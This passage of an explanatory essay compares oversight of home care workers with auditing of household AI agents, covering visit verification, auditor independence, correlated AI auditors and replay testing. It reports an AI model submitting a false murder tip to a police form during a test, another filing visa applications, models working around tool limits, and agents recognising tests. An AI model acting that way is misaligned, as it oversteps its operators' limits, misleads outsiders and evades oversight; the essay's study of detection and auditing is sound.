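A carer in a private house usually works without colleagues, and there may be no other patient nearby to overhear. US home care agencies rely partly on supervisory visits. Under Medicare's rules, when a patient also gets skilled care such as nursing or therapy, a nurse or therapist must visit at least every 14 days to check the aide's work. The aide doesn't have to be there, so the visitor often just asks the patient how things are going. Someone must also watch each aide at work at least once a year, but the aide knows when she is being watched. If she works 1,500 hours a year and a nurse watches for one hour, the agency has seen less than 0.1 percent of her work.

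A supervising nurse can learn a good deal from the patient's skin, refrigerator and pill box, which show the results of many unobserved visits. Patients who get only personal care through Medicaid, such as help with washing and meals, may see a supervisor less often, depending on the state.

A 2016 law required states to introduce electronic visit verification for Medicaid-funded personal care and, later, home health care. For each visit, the system must record the service, who received it, who provided it, the date, the place, and the start and end times. The aide usually checks in through a phone app that records the location, or by calling from the client's landline.

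Visit verification is good at detecting one kind of fraud, billing for visits that never took place, and it also shows when a half-hour visit lasted only nine minutes. But it can't distinguish an aide who spends an hour bathing a man and cooking his breakfast from one who spends it watching his television. Suppose that in 100 scheduled visits, aides miss four and skip the bath in six others. Verification can detect only the four missed visits. If the agency then makes sure that nobody misses a visit, its attendance record will be perfect, but aides will still skip the bath in six of every 100 visits.

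The records have gaps even as proof of attendance. A relative who is the paid carer can check in without doing any work. Phones fail and aides forget to check in, so agencies must be able to correct entries by hand. An auditor should look closely at an agency that corrects a third of them. Some disabled people object to the location tracking because it records where they go whenever a carer goes with them.

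Inspections of the agencies don't fill the gap. States, or private bodies Medicare accepts in their place, inspect a Medicare-certified agency at least every three years, compared with about once a year for a nursing home. Inspectors need the patient's permission to watch care, so the homes they see are probably better than average. A patient who fears losing a carer, or whose son is taking her money, seems less likely to agree. The agency's files don't make up for this, because agencies leave many serious falls out of their assessments.

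Some agencies that provide only personal care need no federal certification, and state rules for them vary widely. For their clients, a relative's weekly visit may be the main form of oversight.

### Who would notice a failing home AI agent

An AI agent's activity record has the same problem as an attendance record. It may prove that the agent sent a woman a reminder at 8:00, but not that she heard it, understood it or took the right pill. To find that out, an auditor needs to ask people, each of whom sees only part of what the agent does.

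| Who might notice | What they could see | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| The user | A wrong parcel, a strange charge, a rude reply | A better offer the agent ignored, or a message it never passed on |
| Others in the household | Odd behavior by a speaker or robot in a shared room | Anything the agent does through the user's email or bank account |
| A visiting carer | Missed medicines, an empty refrigerator, a confused or frightened client | The cause, since the carer can't see the agent's settings or history |
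| People who receive its messages | A false or strange message | That software wrote it, and whom to tell |

Users can usually report what an agent did, but they often miss what it failed to do. A visiting aide may notice more of these omissions because she sees whether the food came and whether the pills are gone. But if she finds an empty refrigerator, she will probably blame the family or the shop. Even if she suspects the agent, she has no account with the developer through which to report it. The client's son may also have bought the agent and be paying her wages, which could make her reluctant to complain.

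An agent's mistakes can harm people outside the household who never agreed to use it. A plumber may get a cancellation that nobody intended, or a doctor's office may get a description of symptoms that the patient never had. In principle these people are the best check on the agent's outgoing messages, but that check failed badly in a recent incident.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

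On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing practice tasks on randomly chosen websites as part of a test. On a site where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved murders, the model filled in and submitted the form as if it were a witness who had seen someone matching the description near the scene. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them in October.

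Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the fullest timeline. Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on October 7. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic said it had notified them as soon as it finished its technical review. But it had shut down the test the day it found the tip, so it could have sent a short warning that day and the details later.

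Each possible witness failed for a different reason. The test had no user who could object. The police received the message, but their system marked it as spam, so no officer read it. That limited the harm, but it also meant that the only outsiders who might have complained never saw the message. A detective who read it would have had no way of knowing that an AI model wrote it. He would have seen a vague tip with no name or contact details, and would probably have dropped it without thinking of Anthropic.

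Anthropic's staff found it only when they went back through old transcripts. They had started in July with cybersecurity tests and reached this kind of task, which they considered lower risk, last. That order was reasonable for a company worried about hacking, but it meant that a false statement about a murder went unnoticed until staff had checked for problems they already knew to look for.

The instructions had the same weakness. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the test's rules banned logins, new accounts, purchases, personal data and anything "destructive", but not submitting forms. A household that tells an agent not to buy anything may forget to tell it not to write to the school.

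Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other cases, including models that worked around limits on their tools or reached data behind a fee. It describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal. That is fair for the tip, although the reason was a spam filter in Philadelphia, not an Anthropic safeguard. The company deserves credit for publishing the cases. It has since built a tool to detect and block such actions, which blocked every case in the report. That is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about those cases when it tested the tool, so the result doesn't show how many new kinds of mistake the tool would catch.

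The incident happened in a test rather than a home, so it doesn't show how often household agents do such things. It is better evidence about detection, which took Anthropic ten weeks even under unusually good conditions. The company owned the logs, could read all of them and had no customer's privacy to protect. A developer that can't read its customers' records may never find a similar message.

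### What the new federal reporting rules leave out

*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that another Anthropic model had filed 20 applications through the State Department's public visa form in May and August. The department processed none of them. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, responded that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. It called this "not optional" but didn't name a penalty.

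Later in October, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents that occur while developers train and evaluate advanced agents. Its main term is the control incident, which Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* as a significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that breaches its operator's limits, whether or not it affects an outsider. The guidance also covers near-misses, which could easily have become control incidents, and asks developers to keep tamper-resistant logs and look for root causes. Hoefer argues that such reports will show which failures recur. This is plausible, because a single false tip looks like a freak event until more are reported.

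Neither measure does much for households, because both rely on the developer to notice an incident and report it. The definition also leaves out the most ordinary harm, which comes from failing to act. Under the same rules, a nursing home would report an aide who broke into the medicine cabinet but not one who slept through a call bell. Similarly, an agent that forgets to pass on a woman's call for help hasn't escaped any control, so the developer wouldn't have to report it.

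Hoefer also points to the time between an incident, its detection and the warning to those affected. Developers should publish all three dates for each incident, since slow detection calls for better monitoring and slow warnings call for a stricter deadline. Average detection times for recent months will look too short because they leave out incidents that haven't been detected yet. A table published in August, for example, would have left out the Philadelphia tip because Anthropic hadn't found it yet.

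### Users who can't complain

The gerontologist Eilon Caspi told KFF Health News that people with dementia may not be able to report a problem or remember the details. Small children may not be able to either. A four-year-old might not know that a voice assistant shouldn't talk to her the way it does. These users are also the least likely to catch an agent's mistake.

Complaint figures will make their problems look rare. As an illustration, suppose that 10 percent of an agent's failures happen to people with dementia, who report 0.1 percent of them, while everyone else reports 2 percent. For every 100,000 failures, the developer will get

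90,000 × 0.02 = 1,800 complaints from other users and 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 from people with dementia.

They experience one in ten of the failures but make only about one in 180 of the complaints. A developer that fixes the most common complaints first will reach theirs last, even if it never meant to neglect them.

An auditor therefore has to ask people directly, as ombudsmen do. With the consent of the user or a legal representative, an interviewer could talk to a random sample of these users and the people who look after them. Murphy's advice about Whorlton Hall also applies. Short satisfaction questions would get brief, polite answers, so the interviewer needs time and should ask about particular days. Talking to families who have stopped using the agent would also help because, like former temporary staff, they have first-hand experience and no reason to defend what they saw.

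### A reporting route outside the agent and its developer

If a user says "report this to the company", many agents could write the complaint themselves. That is convenient for a complaint about a wrong parcel, but an agent reporting on its own conduct may describe the problem wrongly or leave out its part in it. If it manages the user's email, it may also handle the reply. A developer's complaints page is better, but the developer then decides what counts as an incident, and the household can't tell whether anyone else has reported the same thing.

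People need at least one route that avoids both. In practice this could be a phone number and a short web address, printed on the device or on a card by the phone, which lead to an office that no developer runs. A few features from long-term care seem worth copying:

- The office should take reports from anyone, including carers, neighbors and people who received a message, and shouldn't ask for an account number.
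- It should keep the caller's name from the developer and the household unless the caller agrees, since a paid carer may be risking her job.
- It should sort reports by urgency, and call back the same day about medicines, calls for help or large payments.
- It should accept near-misses, such as a daughter who stops an agent from sending the wrong dose to the pharmacy.

Recipients can't report an agent that they take for a person, so an agent that writes to a stranger should identify itself as software and include the reporting address. Many forms have no field for this information, but an agent could put it in the text of its message. The message to the Philadelphia police would still have been in their spam folder, but any officer who opened it would have known that software sent it.

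For clients with dementia, the visiting aide may be the best person to ask whether a device seems to be causing problems in the home. She already checks in and out on a phone app, which could include this question once a week. She would probably answer by reflex after a while, as people do with approval screens, so the question should appear rarely, and a yes should connect her to a person.

An office that takes complaints about AI agents in homes would receive many mistaken reports. People would blame the agent for late deliveries and for bills they forgot, and investigators would often be unable to prove anything, as they are with nursing home complaints. Auditors should use the reports to decide where to look, and shouldn't count them toward a score until someone has checked them.

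The auditor can also test the reporting route. Some volunteer households could report a harmless planted fault, half through the agent and half through the independent number, and the auditor would count how many reports reached the developer's incident log and how long they took. The auditor could then ask the agent how to complain about it. If the agent offers only to pass the message on, the developer should change how it responds.

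## Who chooses and pays the auditor, and what follows a bad finding

An auditor who hears about a fault in an AI agent, or finds one in its records, still has to be willing to report it. A state nursing home inspector has little to lose by reporting a fault, because the home doesn't choose or pay the inspector and can't switch to a more lenient one. Inspectors don't need to be lenient to keep a client, though they may be lenient for other reasons, as the federal repeat inspections showed.

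Many other auditors need to keep their clients. American hospitals and home health agencies can pay a private accreditor to inspect them instead of the state. Federal checks on hospitals have repeatedly found serious problems that accreditors missed, and some accreditors also sell advice to the organizations they inspect. Developers of AI agents usually choose their own auditors too. The best evidence on whether it matters who chooses the auditor comes from Indian factories.

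### Random auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to have a yearly audit by an outside firm. The auditors visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator. Each plant picked its own auditor and negotiated the fee, which averaged about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480). A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

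Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
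- Engineering colleges measured a random 20 percent of the readings again without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to these re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors often reported false readings. They reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but re-checks found 59 percent over it. Nearly three-quarters of the reported readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, where they would pass without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit.

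The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more honestly about the plants the researchers assigned to them, so the improvement didn't come from more honest firms joining the experiment.

About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that difference, and capping their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The evidence that auditors became more honest is much stronger than the evidence on how much cleaner the plants became.

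Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. But some of the changes probably work only together. A higher fee gives auditors no reason to be honest if nobody checks their readings, and checks are weaker if plants can still hire auditors known for leniency.

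### How far the result carries over

A developer that hires its own auditor creates the same conflict of interest as an industrial plant that hires its own. The remedy used for plants may be harder to apply to agents, because a second team can check a chimney reading by sampling again, but two honest auditors may disagree about whether an agent pressured a confused man into a purchase. A bonus for accuracy would therefore work better for findings about wrong payments and missed reminders than for judgments about tone.

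Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms. If only three firms can audit home AI agents, a developer will soon know them all and may offer them other work, even if auditors are assigned at random. Auditors also need time to learn a developer's systems. Where this takes a long time, as in financial auditing, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year.

Plants under both sets of rules knew when the auditor was coming, so they could run their filters harder that day. The reform made auditors report their measurements more honestly, but the day they measured still might not have been typical. Similarly, an auditor with no conflict of interest can still get misleading results from an AI agent if its model recognizes the test.

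The experiment lasted only two years, and auditors might eventually have learned to collude with the colleges that checked them. Still, its evidence is much better than any we have for a method of paying AI auditors. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300.

### When a breach still pays

Honest reports changed behavior only at the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator mostly reserved severe penalties for them. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, over 70 percent of the regulator's actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off its power. For plants less than 1.5 times over the limit, the figure was below 10 percent.

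Economists express this as a deterrence condition. If an operator cares only about money, a breach doesn't pay when

*p* × *F* > *g*,

where *p* is the chance that the regulator detects and punishes the breach, *F* is the penalty and *g* is what the operator gains. Suppose that a nursing home leaves one night aide's shift unfilled all year and saves $200 a night, or $73,000. If there is a 20 percent chance of a $20,000 fine, the expected penalty is only $4,000. The fine would have to exceed $365,000 to make the breach unprofitable. Better detection alone wouldn't be enough either, because even a certain fine of $20,000 is less than the home saves.

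CMS can fine a home more than $25,000 for each day it puts residents in immediate jeopardy, but most fines have been far smaller. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2007 that the median daily fine was $350 to $500, when the maximum for breaches short of immediate jeopardy was $3,000. A home that gives up its right to a hearing pays 35 percent less. CMS can also halve some fines if the home reported the problem itself and fixed it promptly.

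A ban on payment for new residents can cost a home more. A home that normally admits ten Medicare patients a month, each bringing in $12,000, loses $120,000 of revenue a month, though it also saves the cost of their care. But CMS normally gives at least 15 days' notice, and a home that corrects the problem in time avoids the ban.

CMS runs the Special Focus Facility program for the worst homes, inspecting them about twice as often and raising the penalties if they don't improve. The program has room for only about 88 homes, or 0.6 percent of the total. CMS can also end a home's Medicare and Medicaid contracts, which usually forces it to close. It rarely does this because frail residents would have to move, often away from their families. Managers know this, so the threat is least believable where no other beds are nearby.

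Some nursing homes comply just long enough to pass inspection. The Government Accountability Office found that almost half of 63 homes with a history of serious problems kept moving in and out of compliance and harming residents. These findings are old, but a home can still escape many penalties by fixing a problem before the next visit. CMS said in 2022 that it would monitor homes for three years after they leave its Special Focus Facility program, which should make brief improvements less worthwhile.

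Fines that rise with each repeat would also help, but only if inspectors catch enough breaches. Suppose the fine for leaving the night shift unfilled starts at $20,000 and doubles each time, and the home has a 20 percent chance of being caught each year. The expected yearly penalty would first exceed the $73,000 saving at the sixth fine, of $640,000, and the home would take about 25 years to incur the first five.

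### Ritualism and graduated penalties

The deterrence condition assumes that managers weigh the expected penalties when deciding whether to comply, and many don't. Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite surveyed managers of Australian nursing homes in the early 1990s and found that the penalties managers expected explained little about whether their homes complied. Professional pride and relations with inspectors also mattered.

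*Regulating Aged Care* (John Braithwaite, Makkai and Valerie Braithwaite, 2007) draws on years of research on inspection in the United States, England and Australia. It warns about ritualism, which means following the required procedures while losing sight of their purpose. For example, a home may hold a residents' meeting every month and keep perfect minutes, but never change anything that residents complain about. Such a home hasn't lied to the inspector and may not have broken a rule.

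They argue that the American system encourages ritualism because inspectors can't give equal attention to all of its hundreds of detailed rules. Australia's system in the early 1990s had 31 broad standards, and inspectors who discussed the evidence with each other and with staff reached fairly consistent judgments.

This can be consistent with the evidence that citations under precise rules change homes' behavior more than citations under vague ones, because homes can comply with a rule without helping residents. A rule requiring a nurse for eight hours a day is precise and serves its purpose fairly directly, since a nurse who is present can usually help someone. A rule requiring a signed care plan is equally precise, but staff can comply without reading the plan. Rules for home AI agents could fail in the same way. If an agent must ask before every purchase, its developer can comply with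 an approval screen that people tap without reading.

Braithwaite and his co-authors recommend a pyramid of graduated responses. The regulator starts with persuasion, moves to warnings and fines if that fails, and closes a home only if its operator still refuses to improve. They add a second pyramid of praise and rewards for homes that do more than the minimum. They argue that punishing first makes willing managers defensive, but that cynical managers will exploit a regulator that only uses persuasion.

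This is convincing in principle, but inspectors can mistake a manager's charm for willingness to comply, and persuasion works less well when everyone knows that the regulator won't close the home. A regulator of AI agents could have more useful steps between persuasion and full suspension. For example, it could suspend an agent's power to make payments while leaving its medicine reminders on. A threat to suspend the whole agent would be less credible, because millions of people might depend on it.

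### Proposals for independent AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues proposed several measures in January 2026 to limit the conflict of interest. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to developers, and people moving between jobs at auditors and developers would wait before starting the new one. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor. The proposal also recommends a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modeled on the body that oversees financial auditors in the United States, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

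The paper is less definite about payment. It calls for urgently exploring ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Gujarat provides a tested starting point. Several of the paper's co-authors work for organizations that evaluate, certify or insure AI systems, so they may benefit if demand for audits grows, but that doesn't make the safeguards less sensible.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes making audits a legal requirement. The legislation he outlines has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced AI. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators, who are supposed to get the same kind of access as employees. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind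 and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) adds that a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and that the government could block training or releases.

David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. He had argued in September that safety was up to developers and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. But *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called for strict limits on the same day as Anthropic.

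The charge has some merit. A large developer can pay for audits more easily than a small one, and Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei published the first part of the plan. But a compulsory wait could also shrink the leader's advantage. Exempting small developers from the expensive requirements would answer part of the objection.

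The choice of auditor is probably a bigger risk than the source of the proposed law. The *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published in June, would oblige developers to engage external evaluators. If developers also choose and pay them, the law would require the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Embedded evaluators may also come to see things as a company's staff do, because they work beside them every day. For this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its inspectors stay at one power plant.

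### Three grades of independence

An auditor the developer doesn't control can still fail if it uses the developer's AI model or relies on records the developer can change. Ghanem and Al-Bander's *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* first proposed in September 2026 that every audit of an AI agent report three grades, each from 0 to 3. "Substrate" here means the components an AI system depends on, such as its model, tools, safety filters and host computers.

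| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What AI components the two share | Who could have altered the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | The same model, tools, safety filters and hosting | The agent, because the evidence is its own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organization | A different model version, but shared tools, filters or hosting | The company that keeps the logs |
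| 2 | A separate organization that the audited company hires and pays | A different model family, supplier and tools, but perhaps the same cloud | Nobody unnoticed once the record is made, though the company could invent it beforehand |
| 3 | An organization that a third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No trained component, and separate access to the data | Only someone who can break the secure hardware or proof system that produced the record |

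The second grade concerns AI that the auditor uses. A human who repeats a check shares none of the agent's components. If a company won't disclose what its system runs on, the second grade can't exceed 1. Whatever the grades, a named person must sign the audit's conclusion.

The lowest of the three grades becomes the overall grade. Suppose a developer hires an outside firm, which uses another supplier's model to examine logs that the developer could edit. The grades are 2, 2 and 1, so the overall grade is 1. If a regulator appoints the firm instead, the first grade rises to 3 but the overall grade stays at 1. Similarly, a nursing home inspector who relies on the home's charts is highly independent of the home but has weak evidence.

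Ghanem and Al-Bander justify this rule by arguing that anyone who wants an undeserved good result needs only one weak point. A captured auditor will approve anything, and false records will fool an honest auditor. The argument is persuasive, but a 2 for payment isn't necessarily worth the same as a 2 for evidence, and the single grade hides large differences. Auditors should publish all three, as the proposal requires.

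A genuine record can still be incomplete. For example, a tamper-proof activity record may leave out every conversation after midnight. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to state what it covers, what it leaves out and whether the observation was complete.

They also calculate how such audits might perform on an agent that checks invoices, using four kinds of fault that the agent has already missed. In their model, an internal team that uses an agent from the same model family and reads ordinary logs reports 5.9 percent of two kinds of fault and none of the other two. Of the faults each is worst at finding, an outside firm that uses the same model family but has tamper-evident records reports only 8.9 percent, while an internal team with different AI and the best records reports 52 percent.

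These numbers depend on values that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, as they make clear, and other plausible values would change the 5.9 percent to between 2.0 and 15.7 percent. The two assume that an outside firm paid by the audited company reports 90 percent of the faults it catches. The Gujarat data suggest this is too high. Re-checks there found about 44 percent of readings over the limit, but auditors reported only about 15.5 percent over it, or roughly 35 percent of the violations. The comparison isn't exact, because some auditors probably never took the measurements. But if the reporting rate is 35 percent instead of 90, even an outside firm with different AI and the best records would report only about 30 percent of the hardest faults, down from 77. Who pays the auditor may therefore matter much more than the paper's figures suggest.

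### Why more copies of an AI auditor add little

A developer might offer to have a hundred AI auditors check its agent. If they all run on the same model, they will tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that there are *n* auditors and that the correlation between any two auditors' mistakes is *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If each auditor's error has variance *v*, the variance of their average is

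(*v* / *n*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

The average of *m* independent auditors would have variance *v* / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the group is worth:

*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

| Number of auditors | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.10 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 1.98 | 1.11 |

As the number of auditors *n* grows, the number of independent opinions they are worth, *m*, approaches 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between auditors. At *r* = 0.5, even a million auditors are worth no more than two independent opinions. Using different suppliers helps less than one might expect. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite Guneet Kohli's finding that nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes, which implies an *r* of about 0.44. But those judges were scoring AI outputs,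 and nobody seems to have measured the correlation for auditors of home agents.

Correlation also makes it likelier that two auditors miss the same fault. If each misses 10 percent of faults and their mistakes are independent, both miss 1 percent. With *r* = 0.5, both miss

0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5 percent.

The formula for *m* describes how accurate an average is, so it can understate the value of a large group when one correct alarm is enough. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare two explanations for the correlation among Kohli's judges, assuming that each judge misses 10 percent of faults. All nine would miss about 4.6 percent of faults if some faults fool every judge, but about 0.9 percent if faults only vary in difficulty. Researchers would have to test groups of at least three on faults they had planted to tell which explanation is right. More auditors will also raise more false alarms,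 which the model doesn't count.

An auditor can avoid shared blind spots more cheaply by using ordinary software for the checks that software can do. A short program that compares an agent's list of purchases with a bank statement will flag a missing payment however well the agent explains it. But the program finds only the discrepancies it was written to detect, so a person or a different AI model still has to examine the rest.

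## What an auditor can examine without watching the household

A nursing home inspector can walk in and ask for last night's charts, but an auditor of home AI agents usually has to work from outside, using tests and records that other people agree to share. For example, a program can check an agent's list of purchases against a bank statement only if the auditor has both.

### How an AI agent differs from a care worker

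Software is much easier to test than a person. An auditor can start thousands of copies of an agent, give each the same medication list with one detail changed, and see which details cause mistakes. An inspector can't watch an aide repeat the same shift even once. Larger samples also let the auditor rule out much lower error rates. At 95 percent confidence, 25 correct doses rule out only error rates above about 11 percent, while 10,000 independent trials without a failure rule out rates above about 3 in 10,000. The auditor can also recreate a past situation, and most of what an agent does through software is logged, whereas nobody records how an aide spoke to a resident.

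A developer can change the agent in every home overnight, whereas an aide who is careful one month will probably be careful the next. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them stop holding. If every small update made findings lapse, few would last a month. An auditor could instead rerun a fixed set of tests after each update and withdraw the findings that the new results contradict.

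Agents also become different from one household to another because they remember things about their users and follow personal settings. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (2026) points out that no single set of tests can cover them all, since the right behavior depends on what each user's agent has stored. For example, the right response to "Order the usual" differs from home to home.

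Even true and harmless memories can cause mistakes. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) reports that agents with memory filled in the details of tool calls wrongly much more often, because they applied personal facts to unrelated tasks. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026), agents with ordinary memories complied with most kinds of harmful request more often than the same models without memory, and the effect was largest when the agent stored detailed episodes. A new account tested in a laboratory will therefore probably look safer than one that a family has used for a year, though nobody knows by how much. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) used scenarios refined until memories had a clear effect, so its results show that agents are susceptible but don't measure how often memories have this effect in ordinary use.

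### Whether care inspection is the wrong model

Someone could reasonably conclude that auditors of AI agents should ignore care inspection. Inspectors visit once a year, draw small samples and argue over grades because they can't repeat a night, copy an aide or read a full record of a shift. Software auditors can do all three, so on this view they don't need the inspectors' workarounds. Car safety looks like a better model. Engineers crash a few cars, and if they find a defect, the manufacturer recalls every car that has it.

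An auditor has no reason to limit an agent's test to 25 tasks just because care inspectors watch 25 doses of medication. Crash tests work because the car in the laboratory is the same as the car on the road and doesn't brake harder during a test. But an agent in a real home has memories that the tested copy lacks, and the copy may recognize the test and behave differently. Much of the harm also happens outside the software and leaves no trace in its log.

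An auditor also depends on the developer or the family for logs of ordinary days, much as an inspector depends on a nursing home's charts. The best evidence about unreported falls came from hospital bills, which were written for another purpose. Care inspection is therefore a good guide to judging records that other people control, though a poor one for designing tests.

### Six sources of evidence

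| Source | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses | Who could alter it | What it reveals about the family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated or furnished home | An invented household and a list of tasks | Failure rates for one version | Real memories and habits | The developer, by training on the tasks or supplying a special version | Nothing |
| Replay of recorded tasks | Past requests and a new version | Predicted failure rates | Rare failures, and requests that people stopped making | Whoever selects the recordings | Whatever the requests contain |
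| Activity record | Tool calls, messages and purchases | A timeline of actions | Failures to act, and anything that went unlogged | Usually the developer | Health, money and friendships |
| Check on the device | The agent's data traffic and a set of rules | Alerts or totals | Whatever the rules don't cover | The author of the check, or the device's owner | Little, if only totals leave the home |
| Volunteer household | Interviews, logs and a look at the results | What happened on particular days | Households that refuse | The family, by forgetting or by acting differently | A great deal |
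| Bank, shop and insurer records | Payments, orders and claims | Events to match against the agent's log | Harm that cost nothing | The company that keeps them, which usually has little reason to | Spending, and often illness or religion |

### Simulated and furnished homes

Simulators let an auditor test dangerous or slow situations without involving a family. In *SimuHome* (2025), switching on a device gradually changes the simulated temperature or humidity, and the clock can be sped up so that researchers can check tomorrow morning's routine without waiting. *SimuHome* tested 18 agents on 600 episodes, and scheduling was the hardest part. *SMH-Bench* (2026) covers 1,100 tasks in homes with up to 135 devices. It scores agents on the final state of the home rather than on what they report having done. The 13 models tested handled direct commands and simple questions fairly well but were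 unreliable with automation, ambiguous requests, personal memories and complicated homes.

Newer models probably do better, but the agents tested did worst on tasks that depend on the particular household, which are also the hardest for an auditor to invent.

In a furnished test home, an auditor can also see whether a robot stops for an actor with a walking frame, or whether someone in the bathroom can hear a reminder. These tests are slow, so they suit dangerous situations better than common ones. The auditor should buy the robot or subscription anonymously, because a developer that knows the address could send a better version there.

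### Replaying recorded tasks

Replay starts from real requests, which makes it harder for the model to recognize as a test. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has a new model write a replacement. Across several releases, the company's predictions of how often a model would misbehave were off by a median factor of 1.5, though the worst errors were much larger. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical estimate would be about 15 or 7.

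GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and almost all conventional tests. This is good evidence that replay makes chat tests harder to recognize, though a newer model might notice differences that GPT-5.2 missed.

Agents are harder to replay because a replay could repeat their real actions, such as ordering groceries. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools in 120,000 sessions in which its employees had used coding agents. With enough background information, the simulated sessions were so realistic that a second model could hardly tell them from real ones. But OpenAI could give the imitating model a copy of the code the agent had worked on, whereas an auditor of a home agent has no record of everything a shop had in stock that day or of how a daughter would have replied to a message.

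Replay can also show which action caused a failure if the environment is fully predictable. The method in *ReplayRCA* (2026) repeats every recorded step, checks that each result is identical, then changes one action and lets the agent continue. As a placebo, it also repeats the original action and lets the agent continue from there. Suppose an agent searched for incontinence pads without checking the size and bought the wrong ones. When the auditor makes it check the size first, 80 of 100 new runs end in the right purchase. When the auditor repeats the original search, 30 of 100 do, because the agent sometimes notices the problem later. Checking the size first therefore raises the success rate by 50 percentage points.

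A replay fails if the record lacks necessary information, such as the exact model version. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) proposes scoring records on such preconditions before anyone attempts a replay. This is sensible because it is useful for an auditor to learn that a developer's records can't support one.

Recorded tasks also leave out anything people never asked the agent to do. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes this point about work that staff diverted or rejected before it entered a queue. At home, if a man stops asking the agent about his pills after one confusing answer, the auditor will have no later pill questions to replay.

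Auditors can also miss rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If an agent handles 30 million messages a week, a failure at that rate would happen 150 times a week.

Outside auditors have much worse material to replay. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that people agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT. The predicted failure rates were within about a factor of three of the real ones on average, which is surprisingly good for chats from 2023 and 2024. However, the errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of failure closest to agents' work than for the rest. An auditor of home agents would need recordings from people who use such agents and agree to share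 them.

### Activity records and what they leave out

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log an agent's inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, and let users inspect what it did for them. Many logs omit some of this. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records a database request but not what the agent asked for or received. A log can also meet an engineer's needs and still be useless in a dispute. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a log may show that the agent booked a trip but not whether the traveler saw the final fare.

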